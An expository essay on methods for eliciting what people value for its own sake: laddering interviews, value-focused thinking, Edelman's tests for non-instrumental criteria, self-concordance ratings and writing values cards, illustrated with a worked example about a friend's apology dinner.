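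Suppose ten shoppers each give one ladder about breakfast. Three want something filling because it helps them concentrate at work, which gives them a sense of accomplishment. Three want something low in sugar because it helps them concentrate, which makes their jobs more secure. Three want something cheap because it saves money, which two of them want for security and one wants for her family. The tenth wants something tasty because it gives him a brief break from his morning routine, and he can't say why that matters.

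| From | Concentrate | Save money | Break from routine | Accomplishment | Security | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | 3 | | | (3) | | |
| Low in sugar | 3 | | | | (3) | |
| Cheap | | 3 | | | (2) | (1) |
| Tasty | | | 1 | | | |
| Concentrate | | | | 3 | 3 | |
| Save money | | | | | 2 | 1 |

The numbers in brackets are counts of indirect links. To draw a hierarchical value map, the analyst chooses a cutoff and leaves out rarer links. With a cutoff of three direct links, the map shows "filling" and "low in sugar" leading to "concentration", which leads to "accomplishment" and "security". "Cheap" leads to "saving money", and the path stops there. The map includes 15 of the 19 direct links that people mentioned.

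You could trace a path on this map from filling to security, although nobody gave that ladder. A careful analyst would see this from the empty cell in the matrix. Reynolds and Gutman's example map, based on made-up data for 67 people, also has a path from crispness to self-esteem, although no ladder contains both. They therefore use the indirect links to judge how strong each chain is.

Three people want to save money but didn't all give the same reason, so the map also makes it look as though they want to save for its own sake. A cutoff of two would restore the link between saving money and security.

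The tenth shopper has disappeared, even though he could give no further reason for wanting a moment's break from routine and so may want it for its own sake. This may not matter to a company planning an advertisement. But the individual ladders are worth keeping if you want to know what each person cares about, because a criterion can matter a great deal to the only person who mentions it.

Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, show how much the counting method and cutoff affect real results. They analysed interviews with 31 Ugandan farmers about where to get banana planting material. Coding produced 88 codes joined by 420 different direct links. For one map, they counted every mention of a link and used a cutoff of six. For another, they counted each farmer only once per link and used a cutoff of four. Each map showed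 12% to 13% of the links, but the first included 15 of the 25 values and the second only 6.

How researchers code answers also affects what the map shows. When Kilwinger and van Dam merged "improved cultivar" and "traditional cultivar" into "cultivar type", the new map showed that farmers chose between cultivars partly for disease resistance, but not that they disagreed about which type was more resistant.

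A missing link is also hard to interpret. Suppose one group of farmers says that using less pesticide saves money and protects their health, while another mentions only money. The second group may care less about health or may not know that the pesticide is harmful.

### Conversations and questionnaires

In soft laddering, the interviewer follows the person's answers in conversation, even when one answer leads to several reasons. In hard laddering, people complete one ladder at a time, usually on a questionnaire, and each answer has to be more abstract than the last. CGIAR, an agricultural research organisation, estimates in its *User guide to means end chain analysis* that a soft laddering study needs about 40 interviews. CGIAR also says that hard laddering works with larger samples but captures fewer of people's own categories.

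Russell, Busson and colleagues (2004), in *A comparison of three laddering techniques*, compared the two approaches among mothers choosing breakfast for their children. They interviewed 49 mothers, gave 46 a paper questionnaire and gave 45 a computer version. Excluding values, the computer version produced the most ladders and the interviews produced the fewest. The interviews produced more links between levels of abstraction. The content of the answers was similar across the three groups.

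Russell and colleagues think the reason is that mothers had to recall their answers in an interview but could recognise them on a questionnaire. They found the map from the interviews hard to interpret, and question whether soft laddering suits studies that need a succinct account of a complex choice. But recognition is a drawback if you want to know what someone actually attended to, because a mother may tick an answer just because it sounds right, as Hannah did when she agreed that she wanted the evening to feel "special".

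Hard and soft laddering can also end a ladder at different points. In their work on tourism, McDonald, Thyne and McMorland point out that the two approaches have different conventions for establishing a person's terminal values, the ones at the top of the ladder. Whether an answer counts as an end may therefore depend partly on which form of the interview the person took.

### Value-focused thinking

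Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, thinks people usually list their options before asking what they want. In his book *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), he argues that they should begin with their values, because options are only means of achieving them.

In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney gives the example of air pollution. People who design pollution standards usually focus on the concentration of pollutants in the air. If they asked the people affected what matters to them, they would hear about health, visibility and jobs. Asking could also lead to better options, since there may be ways to protect health that don't involve the standard.

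He distinguishes fundamental objectives, which are the things you care about in a decision, from means objectives, which matter because they help achieve the fundamental ones. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, applies this to a pipeline. Fewer accidents are a means to saving lives, protecting the environment and keeping the pipeline running. Keeping it running is a means to higher revenue and lower repair costs. The article warns against scoring options on both kinds of objective, because this can count the same benefit twice. For example, an engineer might give safer valves points for preventing an expensive accident and again for lowering repair costs.

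Asking why is one of several questions an analyst needs. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four of them, from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. The table shows how Hannah might answer them about her dinner with Daniel.

| Question | What it brings out | What Hannah might say |
|---|---|---|
| Why is that important? | The end that a means serves | It had to be quiet "so I could say it properly." |
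| How can this objective be achieved? | A means to the end | "Get the corner table." |
| What do you mean by that? | What a vague objective consists of | Properly means "he wouldn't have to make it all right." |
| Of what more general objective is this an aspect? | The whole that something is part of | Letting him be angry is part of "a real apology." |

The first two questions build a network of means and ends, and the last two build a hierarchy of objectives. A chapter-by-chapter summary of *Value-Focused Thinking* illustrates the hierarchy with car accidents, where reducing child casualties is part of reducing human casualties, not a cause of it. The network shows causes, and should include only means that the decision-maker can realistically control. Drawing the two structures often reveals a missing objective, which is useful because, as Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) note, firms often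 consider too few criteria.

A ladder can't show this difference because it has only one kind of link. It would link "letting him be angry" to "a real apology" in the same way that it links "low in sugar" to "concentrate".

But a fundamental objective isn't always a non-instrumental criterion. In the pipeline example, costs and revenue are fundamental even if nobody wants money for its own sake. Values in Keeney's sense cover what you care about "in a specific decision situation", so the analyst can stop asking why once the answers go beyond the decision. For example, an analyst helping a pipeline company buy valves doesn't have to ask what the company's profits are for.

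Keeney (1999), in *The value of Internet commerce to the customer*, reports a larger application. He and his colleagues asked more than a hundred people about the advantages and drawbacks of online shopping, sorted the answers into 25 categories of objectives, and divided these into means and fundamental objectives. *Measuring Factors that Influence the Success of Internet Commerce* later turned this division into two questionnaires, treating trust in the seller as a means objective and the value of the product as a fundamental one.

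Putting trust under "means" makes sense if you are designing a shop, since most customers want a trustworthy seller so that they get what they paid for. But some may not want to deal with a dishonest seller even if their parcels always arrive. For them, honesty is a non-instrumental criterion, and classifying trust as a means for everyone hides this.

### Rokeach's two kinds of value

Reynolds and Gutman's example ends in four values: accomplishment, family, belonging and self-esteem. Lists like this draw heavily on the work of the social psychologist Milton Rokeach. He had people rank 18 terminal values (goals such as happiness, family security and self-respect) and 18 instrumental values (ways of behaving, such as being honest, ambitious or helpful).

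Kilwinger and van Dam list Rokeach's work among the theories behind laddering. They describe ladders that go from attributes to consequences, then to instrumental values and finally terminal values. *A „means-end” elmélet és a létrázás alkalmazása a piackutatásban*, a Hungarian article on market research, likewise describes maps with Rokeach's values at the top.

Rokeach's term "instrumental" is easy to misread because he used it for ways of behaving, which people can care about for their own sake. Edelman came to see honesty as part of a good friendship, but Rokeach's survey would still classify it as instrumental. An interviewer who followed the survey would keep asking Edelman why honesty mattered until he said something like "true friendship", which is on the terminal list, and might then record honesty as only a means to friendship.

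### When the last answer isn't the end

Reynolds and Gutman's interviewers sometimes asked why again when a respondent had no further reason to give. One man told his interviewer that he liked a full-bodied wine cooler after work because it felt good to drink something satisfying. When she asked why that mattered, he said, "Because it is. I just enjoy it."

The interviewer treated this as a block and asked the respondent what he would drink if he didn't have a cooler. He said he would probably have a light beer, but that he finds it hard to stop drinking beer and then falls asleep before he can talk to his wife. The final ladder therefore goes from full-bodied taste to good family life.

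His marriage may well be a reason to choose coolers over beer, but it isn't why he enjoys the taste. We would expect him to say "I just enjoy it" if he wanted the taste for its own sake, so the interviewer should have recorded the taste as a possible end and started a new ladder for the beer.

People can stop giving reasons before they reach something they value for its own sake. Reynolds and Gutman note that some stop because they have never thought about the question or because it has become too personal. They also say their technique makes people "think critically" about how a product connects to their motives, so some of the reasons people give may have first occurred to them during the interview.

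If you keep asking why, the answers tend to become vague. Suppose you ask Hannah why it mattered that Daniel wouldn't have to make it all right. She says she wanted to give him a real apology. You ask why, and she says he's her friend. You ask why that matters, and she says, "Everyone needs people." An analyst would probably code this as "belonging".

One of Reynolds and Gutman's drinkers ends at the same value as Hannah. He chose wine coolers at a party because he didn't want to get drunk, embarrass himself and miss the next invitation. If you compared only their last answers, you would conclude that he and Hannah chose by the same value, because what Hannah cared about is lower on her ladder.

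Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, tested whether ladders have a clear direction. They interviewed 20 students about potential employers and picked the eleven concepts that came up most often as ends, such as "feel fine" and "personal development". They then sent out a questionnaire on whether each concept led to each of the others, with the two directions for each pair in separate places, and analysed 136 complete replies.

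When students said that A leads to B, the odds that they also said B leads to A were about 3.3 times as high on average, after the model allowed for how often each student chose each concept as a means or an end. If means and ends formed a hierarchy, students should rarely have accepted both directions. Students varied a lot, with estimates leaning towards two-way links for 56% and one-way links for 36%. Van Rekom and Wierenga found the same overall tendency among employees of a Dutch software company.

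This doesn't show that all ladders lack direction. The students' concepts were the ones that interviewees most often gave as ends, and the software company's came from the upper half of its map. Nobody asked whether an end such as security also leads to a concrete attribute such as cheap porridge. A student can also believe that feeling fine helps her develop without wanting to feel fine for that reason. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone looking for the final end, because they would look in the upper part of the ladder.

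The students also rated how important each concept was to them. A concept's height on the map drawn from the interviews had almost no relation to its importance (r = −0.09). The number of links it had in either direction predicted importance much better (r = 0.74), though this is based on only eleven concepts. Van Rekom and Wierenga suggest that interviewees may reach a well-connected concept fairly early, and that further questions then lead them away from it. The concepts at the top of the ladder may therefore be there partly because the interviewer kept asking.

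The published version, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data* (2007), says that researchers need to test for a hierarchy rather than assume one. Phillips and Reynolds defend laddering in *A hard look at hard laddering* (2009). They review studies that disagree about the hierarchy and attribute the disagreement to researchers violating the method's assumptions, but they also call for more research on how much those assumptions matter.

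The same answer can also be an end for one person and a means for another. Some of the Ugandan farmers wanted to expand their farms for the sake of expanding, while others wanted to expand so they could earn more money or have enough food. An answer low on the ladder can also be part of the end above it, as talking closely with an old friend is part of reconnecting. Someone who keeps only the top answer loses that part, which is often what the person answering was looking for.

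### Asking what a person attends to

In Edelman's interview, if someone says he values honesty, the interviewer asks what he attends to when he is being honest, rather than why honesty is important.

If you ask the two friends who both claim to value honesty why it matters, both might say that it builds trust, that trust keeps friends close, and that nobody wants to be lonely. Their ladders would be identical. If you ask what they attend to, one will describe her own feelings and the other will describe the false impressions he tries to prevent, which shows how differently they choose what to say.

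A detailed description of how someone applies a criterion doesn't show whether the criterion is non-instrumental. Someone who checks each word for precision because his boss fires people who speak imprecisely could describe those checks in detail. If you asked him why he makes them, he would mention his boss straight away.

Asking why works best when someone mentions a feature of an option, such as price, sugar content or a quiet room. People often want these features as a means to something else, and knowing what that is may help them think of other ways to get it. When someone uses a word like "honesty", "family" or "security", which can mean many different things, it works best to ask what they attend to.

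You can use both questions in one interview. Hannah wanted somewhere quiet, with no time limit. When you ask why each of these mattered, she gives the same reason, that she had something difficult to say and wanted to say it properly. When two ladders lead to the same reason, it is a good time to stop asking why. You can then ask her what she would look for in a place where she could say it properly, and she can tell you about the corner table, and about Daniel being free to go outside if he was angry.

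## Testing whether a criterion is non-instrumental

Hannah has told you what she looked for in a restaurant and why some of it mattered to her, but you still don't know which of her six criteria she cared about in their own right. Edelman suggests several questions for finding out in his 2021 paper. In his online textbook, *Values-Based Data Science & Design*, he adds a question about whether life would seem lesser without the criterion.

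| Question | An answer that suggests a means | An answer that suggests more than a means |
|---|---|---|
| Why is it wise to look for this here? | A few reasons, all about one outcome | Many unconnected reasons, and a feeling that there are more to find |
| If you got those benefits anyway, would you stop looking for it? | "Yes, and I'd be glad to think about something else." | "No, I'd still look for it." |
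| Would you let a clone do it, or automate it? | "Gladly." | "No, I want to do that myself." |
| While you do it, do you keep an eye on the result? | "Yes, in case it isn't working." | "No, I'm only thinking about what I'm doing." |
| Would your life seem lesser if you never attended to it? | "No." | "Yes." |

Edelman wrote these questions for policies that people follow regularly, but people also care about things that never become policies. An early draft in *Values-Based Data Science & Design* describes Brenda, who watches a bird over her morning tea and suddenly sees the two of them as fellow explorers of what it's like to be alive. She finds this profoundly meaningful but has no idea how to repeat it. Hannah, too, may never need to make another apology like this one. She can answer most of the questions about that one dinner, but the question about a lesser life only makes sense for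 something more general, such as leaving people free to be angry with her.

### Few reasons or many

Asking for reasons shows how many parts of a person's life a criterion connects to. Edelman pictures someone's idea of the good life as a web of values and practices, each of which supports many others. Instrumental criteria lie outside the web, connected to it by thin lines. Edelman's *Values-Based Data Science & Design* also asks readers to imagine a thousand attentional policies that reinforce one another, some for talking about feelings and others for gardening or cooking. A policy in this set should benefit many parts of the person's life, and the person may keep discovering new benefits.

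But money has diffuse benefits too, and Hannah had a single reason for wanting to apologise. Her answer is most useful as a list of the benefits she has in mind, which you need before you can ask her to imagine getting them some other way.

### If the benefits came anyway

Edelman's examples mix two versions of this question. In one, a driver discovers that he would crash whether or not he watched the road, so watching it is futile. In the other, a man who opens up to his friends discovers that he could magically have the same benefits without opening up, so opening up is unnecessary.

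To test whether a criterion is non-instrumental, it is better to suppose that its purpose has been met some other way than to suppose that it no longer serves that purpose. A cook who loves her enamelled pan would throw it out if it broke, but she could say she would still like to use it even if someone else's kitchen supplied her with perfectly fried eggs every morning.

Coren (2023), in *Testing for intrinsic value, for us as we are*, considers a more demanding test, in which you first imagine something without any of its good consequences, then judge whether what remains is still good. Coren argues that ordinary people have "an astonishingly difficult time" with this, because the conditions for taking the first step work against taking the second. He is asking whether things are good, but someone being interviewed would face the same difficulty. It is easier to imagine supplying the benefits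 than removing them, and you only have to supply the ones the person mentioned.

This question can also reveal ends that a chain of why-questions misses. Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023), which accompanies an online test of what people value for its own sake, gives the example of Jordan, who plays the violin to express emotions. Expressing them brings Jordan connection and catharsis, which bring happiness and inner peace, and Jordan wants those for their own sake. Clearer Thinking concludes that happiness and peace are the only things Jordan mentions valuing intrinsically. But the example doesn't include the question of whether a pill that gave the same happiness and peace would do instead. If Jordan would take the pill and still play, Jordan values the violin for more than its effects.

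People sometimes answer a hypothetical question as if they didn't believe its premise. A driver may say he'd keep watching the road even in a car that couldn't crash, simply because he has never been in one and wouldn't trust it.

Others reply that the benefits couldn't come any other way. If a woman says that closeness couldn't come without honesty, you can ask whether she thinks honesty makes people close or is part of being close.

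### Handing it to a clone

The clone question detects whether someone values doing the thing herself. It misses ends she is happy to have others look after, like her daughter's safety at the playground.

People also refuse the clone for reasons that have little to do with the criterion. They may expect it to do the job badly, or they may want the credit themselves. You can address the first worry by telling them the clone is exactly as good at the job as they are.

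The clone question should also specify how much the clone would take over. A mother might love to have someone else cook tonight but hate the thought of never cooking for her children again. If she answers the clone question with tonight in mind, and then says her life would be worse if she never cooked for them, her answers will look inconsistent even though they are consistent.

### Watching the result

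If you use a criterion as a means to an end, you have reason to check whether it's working. A man who tries to be precise because he wants to keep his job will probably watch his boss's face as he talks. By contrast, Edelman expects someone following a CAP to give it her whole attention, without worrying about what she is achieving.

Habit makes this test unreliable, since most drivers watch the road without checking whether doing so keeps them alive. People also watch results closely when they care about someone. Hannah would watch Daniel's face throughout her apology, and the apology would be worse if she didn't. Edelman's wording partly allows for such cases, because he asks whether the person monitors an outcome so that she can reconsider what she is doing. If Daniel looked angry, Hannah wouldn't conclude that apologising was the wrong method and try something else.

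### A lesser life

Asking whether life would seem lesser is stricter than the other questions. Take a gambler who thinks of nothing but the slot machine while he plays. He wouldn't let a clone play for him, and he would keep playing even if you gave him the winnings in advance, so he isn't playing only for money. But he may well say his life would be better if he never thought about slot machines again.

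What he looks for in a machine is non-instrumental, but it isn't a CAP, because he doesn't regard it as part of living well. The same is often true of less harmful tastes, such as a taste for éclairs. Whether you keep such criteria on the list depends on whether you want everything a person chooses for its own sake or only what they regard as part of living well.

This question can mislead in two ways. People may say yes only because not attending to something would have bad consequences. For example, a life in which you never watched the road would be lesser because a crash would cut it short. So you have to ask people to imagine that nothing bad follows from not attending. People also readily say yes about anything that sounds admirable.

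### Hannah's six criteria

Here is how Hannah might answer about each of her criteria.

| Criterion | Reasons | If the benefit came anyway | Hand it over? | Watches the result? | Life lesser without it? | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open on Sunday evening | One: to get in | Stops checking | Yes | Only until they sit down | No | Instrumental |
| Affordable | One: Daniel can pay half | Stops checking | Yes | Yes, when he reads the menu | No | Instrumental |
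| Quiet enough to talk | Two: hearing each other and feeling close | Isn't sure | The search, yes | No, once they're talking | Perhaps | Unsettled |
| No pressure to leave | One: time to finish | Stops checking | Yes | Yes, she'd watch the clock | No | Instrumental |
| Food the friend can eat | Two: his health and thinking of him | Stops asking about gluten, but wants to have thought of him | No | Yes, in case he feels ill | Yes, if she never thought about what friends need | Partly an end |
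| Room to say something difficult | One: she owed him an apology | Still wants it | The booking, but not the apology | Yes, she watches his face | Yes | Non-instrumental |

Nearly every question classifies opening hours, price and the time limit as means. But she looked at price to spare Daniel embarrassment, which she may care about in its own right. Sparing him embarrassment therefore belongs on the list too, and the same questions apply to it.

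Edelman would count two of her answers about having room to say something difficult as signs that she wants it as a means to something else. She gives one reason and watches Daniel closely, and she would happily let someone else book the table. But suppose Daniel had texted her before dinner to say he'd forgiven her. She would already have had forgiveness, the obvious benefit of apologising. If she says she'd still have wanted to apologise, somewhere he could be angry if he needed to be, then she wasn't looking for such a place only to be forgiven.

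### Quiet, and food Daniel can eat

Quiet may be only a means to intimacy. You could ask Hannah to suppose that she and Daniel could hear each other perfectly in the tapas bar, even with the football on. If she says that would have been fine, she wanted quiet so that they could talk. If she says Daniel would have kept looking at the screen, she has named another means, his attention. But if she says, "It wouldn't be the same. I like it when neither of us has to say anything," then quiet is part of the closeness she was looking for.

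If she isn't sure, recalling past experiences may help more than imagining new ones. Edelman's draft gives the example of Andrew, who was honest in order to save democracy and found it meaningful. To find out whether the meaning came from his vision of an honest society or from taking action on the biggest problem he could see, Edelman would ask about times when Andrew had one without the other. For example, he would ask whether it was meaningful when Andrew went to the library to look for new ways of taking action, with no clear vision in mind.

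You can ask Hannah about a time when she felt close to someone somewhere loud. If she once talked all night beside a speaker at a festival and wouldn't change anything about it, quiet is probably a means. You can also ask her about a quiet evening when nobody said much. She might remember long drives with Daniel as the best part of their friendship.

Food is harder because Daniel has coeliac disease. A meal that made him ill would ruin the evening whatever Hannah valued, so this urgent reason is enough to explain why she checked. Suppose he could take a tablet that made any meal safe for one night. She would stop asking about gluten, so gluten-free dishes are a means to keeping him well.

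Now suppose Hannah had forgotten about Daniel's diet and the restaurant turned out to be safe by luck. Daniel would still be fine, but Hannah might mind and say, "I'd want to have thought of it." That would suggest that she values keeping his needs in mind, and that checking the menu was how she did it that night. You would then write down two criteria, food that won't make him ill and remembering what he needs, and only the first would be merely a means.

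### What the questions miss

As the food example shows, necessities that people also cherish are easy to misclassify. People mention the necessity first, as Janet did with feeding her children, and it explains the choice, so the interviewer has no obvious reason to ask more. It helps to ask about a similar occasion when that necessity didn't apply. If Hannah also remembers that another friend can't stand coriander, and picks restaurants accordingly, she isn't only preventing illness.

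People can also care about things they no longer attend to. Carla, in Edelman's early draft, is so used to being vulnerable with friends that she never thinks about it. She may not mention it in an interview about what she attends to, and she has no task to imagine giving to a clone.

Edelman accepts this omission, because for every person like Carla, someone else will still have to pay attention to being vulnerable. That's reasonable if you are collecting values from a whole population, but it doesn't help if you are interviewing Carla. You could ask her about making new friends, or about a time when she found it hard to open up. Edelman thinks vulnerability might become meaningful to her again if she changed friend groups and had to attend to it.

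### Habit, guilt and borrowed ideals

The questions can also make a criterion look non-instrumental when it isn't. A man who has read ingredient labels for thirty years may say he would keep reading them even if all food were safe, but that could be pure habit. An interviewer can check by asking whether he would mind if he woke up one day and no longer did it. If he would hardly notice, he probably doesn't value it for its own sake.

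A woman who visits her mother out of guilt may refuse to send a clone because doing so would make her feel even worse. You could ask her to suppose that her mother sincerely preferred to spend Sunday afternoons alone. If she only feels relieved, guilt was probably her main reason for going, whereas disappointment would mean she wanted to see her mother. Many people would feel both relief and disappointment, and guilt can itself come from caring about someone. Hannah felt guilty about missing the funeral because Daniel mattered to her.

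Ideals adopted under social pressure are harder to detect. The person can often give plenty of reasons for them, learned from other people, and will probably say that life would be lesser without them. Edelman doesn't count a standard as a CAP if someone follows it merely to conform. You can ask what the person would do if nobody would ever find out, or if all their friends stopped caring about the standard. But having learned a criterion from others isn't a reason to dismiss it, since people learn most of what they care about that way.

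Edelman's check for whether a policy is real also helps here. If someone has adopted "being completely present" as an ideal but can't name a recent occasion when they looked for a way to do it, they have described something they admire rather than a criterion they use when choosing.

### When the answers conflict

Edelman has no data to support his claim that the signs in his 2021 paper almost always coincide. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether two interviewers would sort the same criteria the same way, or whether people would give the same answers a month later.

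Klingefjord and colleagues told their chatbot to "sanity check" that each policy was constitutive, but reported no figures on how well it did so. In the one full conversation they published, the chatbot asks a Christian participant whether consulting the Bible makes her more confident in her decisions, which is a question about a benefit. It never asks about clones or about getting the benefits some other way. The values card it then writes for her includes attending to the consequences of not adhering to her beliefs. By Edelman's own test, attending to consequences would be a reason to suspect that the policy is a means to something else.

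Even if the answers tend to agree, that may be weak evidence that they are correct. The clone question and the question about benefits that come anyway are so similar that their answers would agree even if both were misleading. An interviewer who has made up her mind after the first answer may also interpret the rest to fit. Some agreement also comes from chance. If four tests each classified 80% of a person's criteria as instrumental, at random and independently, all four would still agree on about 41% of the criteria (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴).

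So when answers conflict, it's better to check first whether they are about the same thing than to count them. Hannah would hand over the booking but not the apology, which are separate tasks. Splitting a criterion in two, as with the food, often removes the conflict.

If a person's answers about a criterion still conflict, finding an instrumental reason among them doesn't rule the criterion out, because it only has to matter partly in its own right. The test is whether she would still care about it if she got its benefits anyway and if habit, guilt and other people's opinions played no part. If she would, the criterion is non-instrumental. If she can't say, the interviewer should record her answers and leave the criterion unsettled.

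### Self-concordance ratings

Psychologists have a questionnaire that asks about guilt and pressure directly. Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being*, call a goal self-concordant if it is consistent with the person's developing interests and core values. To measure this, they had people rate four reasons for pursuing a goal, from 1 (not at all for this reason) to 9 (completely for this reason). The score is

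self-concordance = (identified + intrinsic) − (external + introjected)

It can range from −16 to 16. The table gives the four reasons, with invented ratings for three goals that Hannah might have.

| Reason for pursuing the goal | Apologise to Daniel | Spend less on food | Watch more football |
|---|---|---|---|
| External: someone else wants you to, or the situation demands it | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Introjected: you would feel ashamed, guilty or anxious if you didn't | 7 | 2 | 1 |
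| Identified: you really believe it's an important goal | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Intrinsic: it's fun and you enjoy it | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Score | 2 | 2 | 9 |

*Study Sheldon & Elliot (1999)*, in the World Database of Happiness, covers 169 American students who each listed ten things they were typically trying to do in daily life and rated their reasons. Their average score was 3.89, so on the whole they thought their goals were more their own than forced on them. The ratings were fairly consistent with one another (α = 0.80, where 1 is perfect consistency). In a second sample in the database, 73 students rated three goals each, and consistency was somewhat lower (α = 0.72).

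Among the 169 students, those with higher scores were happier at the start of the semester (r = 0.29) and three months later (r = 0.19). These modest correlations account for about 8% and 4% of the variation in happiness. They could also partly reflect mood, since a cheerful student may find more of her goals enjoyable.

Self-concordance had no significant effect of its own on later happiness once the analysis controlled for the students' initial happiness and how far they had achieved their goals. But students gained slightly more happiness from achieving goals when the goals were self-concordant (interaction β = 0.11).

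This fits Sheldon and Elliot's theory that people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals and so achieve more of them. They also propose that achieving these goals improves well-being more than achieving other goals, because it satisfies people's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness along the way. The model fitted three longitudinal data sets, and researchers still use it. For example, *From Motives to Optimal Functioning* investigates whether self-concordant goals explain how people's motives for seeking well-being affect the outcome.

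None of this shows that the ratings can be used to separate ends from means, and they weren't designed for that. In the table, apologising to Daniel and spending less on food have the same score, although Hannah wants to save money only for what it buys. She can "really believe" that a goal is important even when it is purely a means. The intrinsic reason covers only fun and enjoyment, so it fits watching football much better than an apology she is dreading. Her guilt also lowers the score for the apology, even though she feels guilty because she cares about Daniel.

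The separate ratings are more useful than the total. You could have Hannah rate the same four reasons for each criterion that seems non-instrumental, with "goal" changed to "thing to look for". If she gave remembering what Daniel needs a 9 for guilt and a 2 for importance, that would be a reason to go back and ask whether she would still want to think of what he needs if he would never know she'd forgotten.

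## Writing the criteria down and matching them between people

After interviewing Hannah, you have a few sorted criteria and some notes in her own words, such as "He could go outside for a bit." Someone who has never met Daniel wouldn't know what that means. To make such criteria usable by other people, Klingefjord and colleagues write them on values cards. A values card lists the CAPs that a person uses together in one context, under a title and a one-sentence summary.

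### What goes on a card

Each CAP begins with a capitalised word for the kind of thing to look for, such as DOUBTS, DETAILS or OPENINGS, followed by a description of which ones. The list of CAPs is the most important part of a card. In their talk, Klingefjord and colleagues told the audience to ignore the title and summary, because the model generates them and they aren't very important. A title still makes a card easier to remember and mention in conversation.

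The list takes this form so that another person can attend to the same things. *Values-Based Data Science & Design* suggests imagining a friend who shares your value but hasn't noticed that they could live by it where they are, and asking whether the card would show them exactly what to attend to. The textbook's other test is whether a stranger could plan a party for you from the card alone. A card that just said "loyalty" would fail both tests.

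Klingefjord and colleagues also want the form to make it possible to tell which people share a value and which don't. A word like "justice" doesn't allow this, because nearly everyone would claim to value it.

Their cards have no line for the context, which they record separately when they link cards in a graph. The older formula in *Writing Out a Value*, a page of Edelman's textbook, starts with the context: in this context, attend to A, B and C, so that some source of meaning is present. A card used on its own also needs the context, because the same person may value being gracious with friends and ruthless in a martial arts class.

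### Three cards for honesty

Klingefjord and colleagues print three cards that people might all call "honesty".

| Card | Summary | What the person attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Match claims to the evidence, and update readily | Doubts due to the limits of their methods; humility in admitting what they don't understand; clarity from separating fact and speculation; purpose in revising a belief |
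| Honest Exchange | Notice how words could mislead, and invite the other person's view | Precise phrasings; details that complete the picture; chances to admit the limits of their knowledge; openings for the other person to contribute |
| Embodied Authenticity | Speak and act in line with the authentic self, even when it's hard | Openness or tightness in the body; moments when words ring true or false; chances to speak from the heart; a settled feeling when words and actions fit |

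Suppose a friend asks three people whether a photography course was worth the money. The first notices that she has taken only one course and has nothing to compare it with, and says so. The second notices that "I enjoyed it" could sound like advice to sign up, and asks what the friend wants to learn. The third starts to say she loved it, feels her chest tighten, and admits that she was bored by the second week. All three are honest, but the friend learns something different from each.

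The cards overlap more than their titles suggest. The first two both include admitting the limits of what one knows, so the same remark could follow from either.

Some of the entries are also hard to follow as instructions. A speaker can take tightness in her chest as a sign that she doesn't mean what she is saying. But she feels the sense of purpose on the first card after revising a belief, so a stranger told to look for "purpose" wouldn't know where to start. *Writing Values on Meaning Supplies*, a companion guide to the textbook, says that feelings and experiences aren't values, because they happen to a person, whereas a value is a way of being or acting.

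### A card for Hannah

You can draft a card by sorting Hannah's notes into when she does this, what she pays attention to and what she gets from it, as *VET Worksheet* suggests. The worksheet also tells the interviewer to read each part back and ask what fits and what to discard. The table shows a poor first attempt and the corrected card.

| Part | First draft | Corrected card |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Kindness | Room to React |
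| Context | Dinner with Daniel | When I owe someone close to me an apology |
| Summary | Be a good friend so that Daniel forgives me. | Apologise somewhere the other person can react honestly. |
| CAP | RESPECT for his feelings | PLACES where they can be angry without being overheard |
| CAP | NOT making him be polite | MEETING POINTS where we're on equal terms, neither host nor guest |
| CAP | AIR for two hearts to breathe | CHANCES for them to step away and come back |
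| CAP | QUIET, so we can talk | Left off for now |
| CAP | DISHES he can eat | Moved to another card |

The title "Kindness" would suit hundreds of other cards, and the textbook calls for one that people won't confuse with nearby values. The context changes because the draft applies only to one evening that is already over.

The draft summary makes the apology a way to get forgiveness. *Writing Out a Value* warns that if the writer expects attending to something to cause the good thing, they have probably described a goal. The draft is also wrong about Hannah, who would still have wanted to apologise if Daniel had already forgiven her.

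"Respect" is too vague for a reader to know what to look for. SNF Paideia's *Effective Norms for Dialogue* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania guide for discussion groups, addresses the same problem in group rules. It replaces "Assume good intentions" with "Don't express snap judgments", and then with the better "Ask clarifying questions". That rule is easy to follow and to observe, but someone can ask clarifying questions while assuming the worst. A concrete rewrite can therefore lose part of the original, so it needs to be checked with the person whose criterion it is. Hannah's concrete version of respect was a table at the back where nobody would hear Daniel if he was angry.

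"Not making him be polite" describes something to avoid. For a similar phrase, "not having to worry about how I look", *Writing Values on Meaning Supplies* suggests asking how the person can be without that worry. You could ask Hannah how Daniel can be when he doesn't have to be polite. She might say, "However he is. Angry, if he's angry." The new summary comes from this answer, and the CAP comes from her reason for rejecting her flat, where he would have been her guest.

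The line about two hearts sounds lovely but wouldn't help anyone choose a restaurant. She actually said he could go outside for a bit.

Quiet stays off the card because Hannah wasn't sure whether she wanted it for its own sake. The food goes on a second card because someone could care about remembering what friends need without caring how people receive apologies, and the textbook recommends separate cards in such cases. Gluten-free dishes were only a means, so that card would list "THINGS a friend can't eat, or finds hard, that they shouldn't have to remind me about".

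A stranger choosing from Hannah's original places with the corrected card would rule out her flat, as she did, but he might well pick the tapas bar, since nobody could overhear Daniel above the football. The card can't reproduce her choice because it leaves out price, opening hours and her need to hear Daniel. To explain or predict what she does, you need to keep these instrumental criteria with the card.

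### How the matching works

Suppose Omar forgot his sister's birthday and wants to apologise. In his interview, he says he looks for a private place where she can shout, neutral ground, a chance for her to take a break, and moments when a hug would help. Here is how Klingefjord and colleagues' system would check whether he and Hannah share a value.

The system keeps a pool of accepted cards, which starts empty. If Hannah comes first, her card goes into the pool. When Omar finishes his interview, the system writes a card for him but doesn't show it to him yet. It turns his CAPs into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents their meaning, and looks for cards in the pool with similar embeddings. It leaves out the title and summary, so two cards don't count as similar just because both are called "Honesty".

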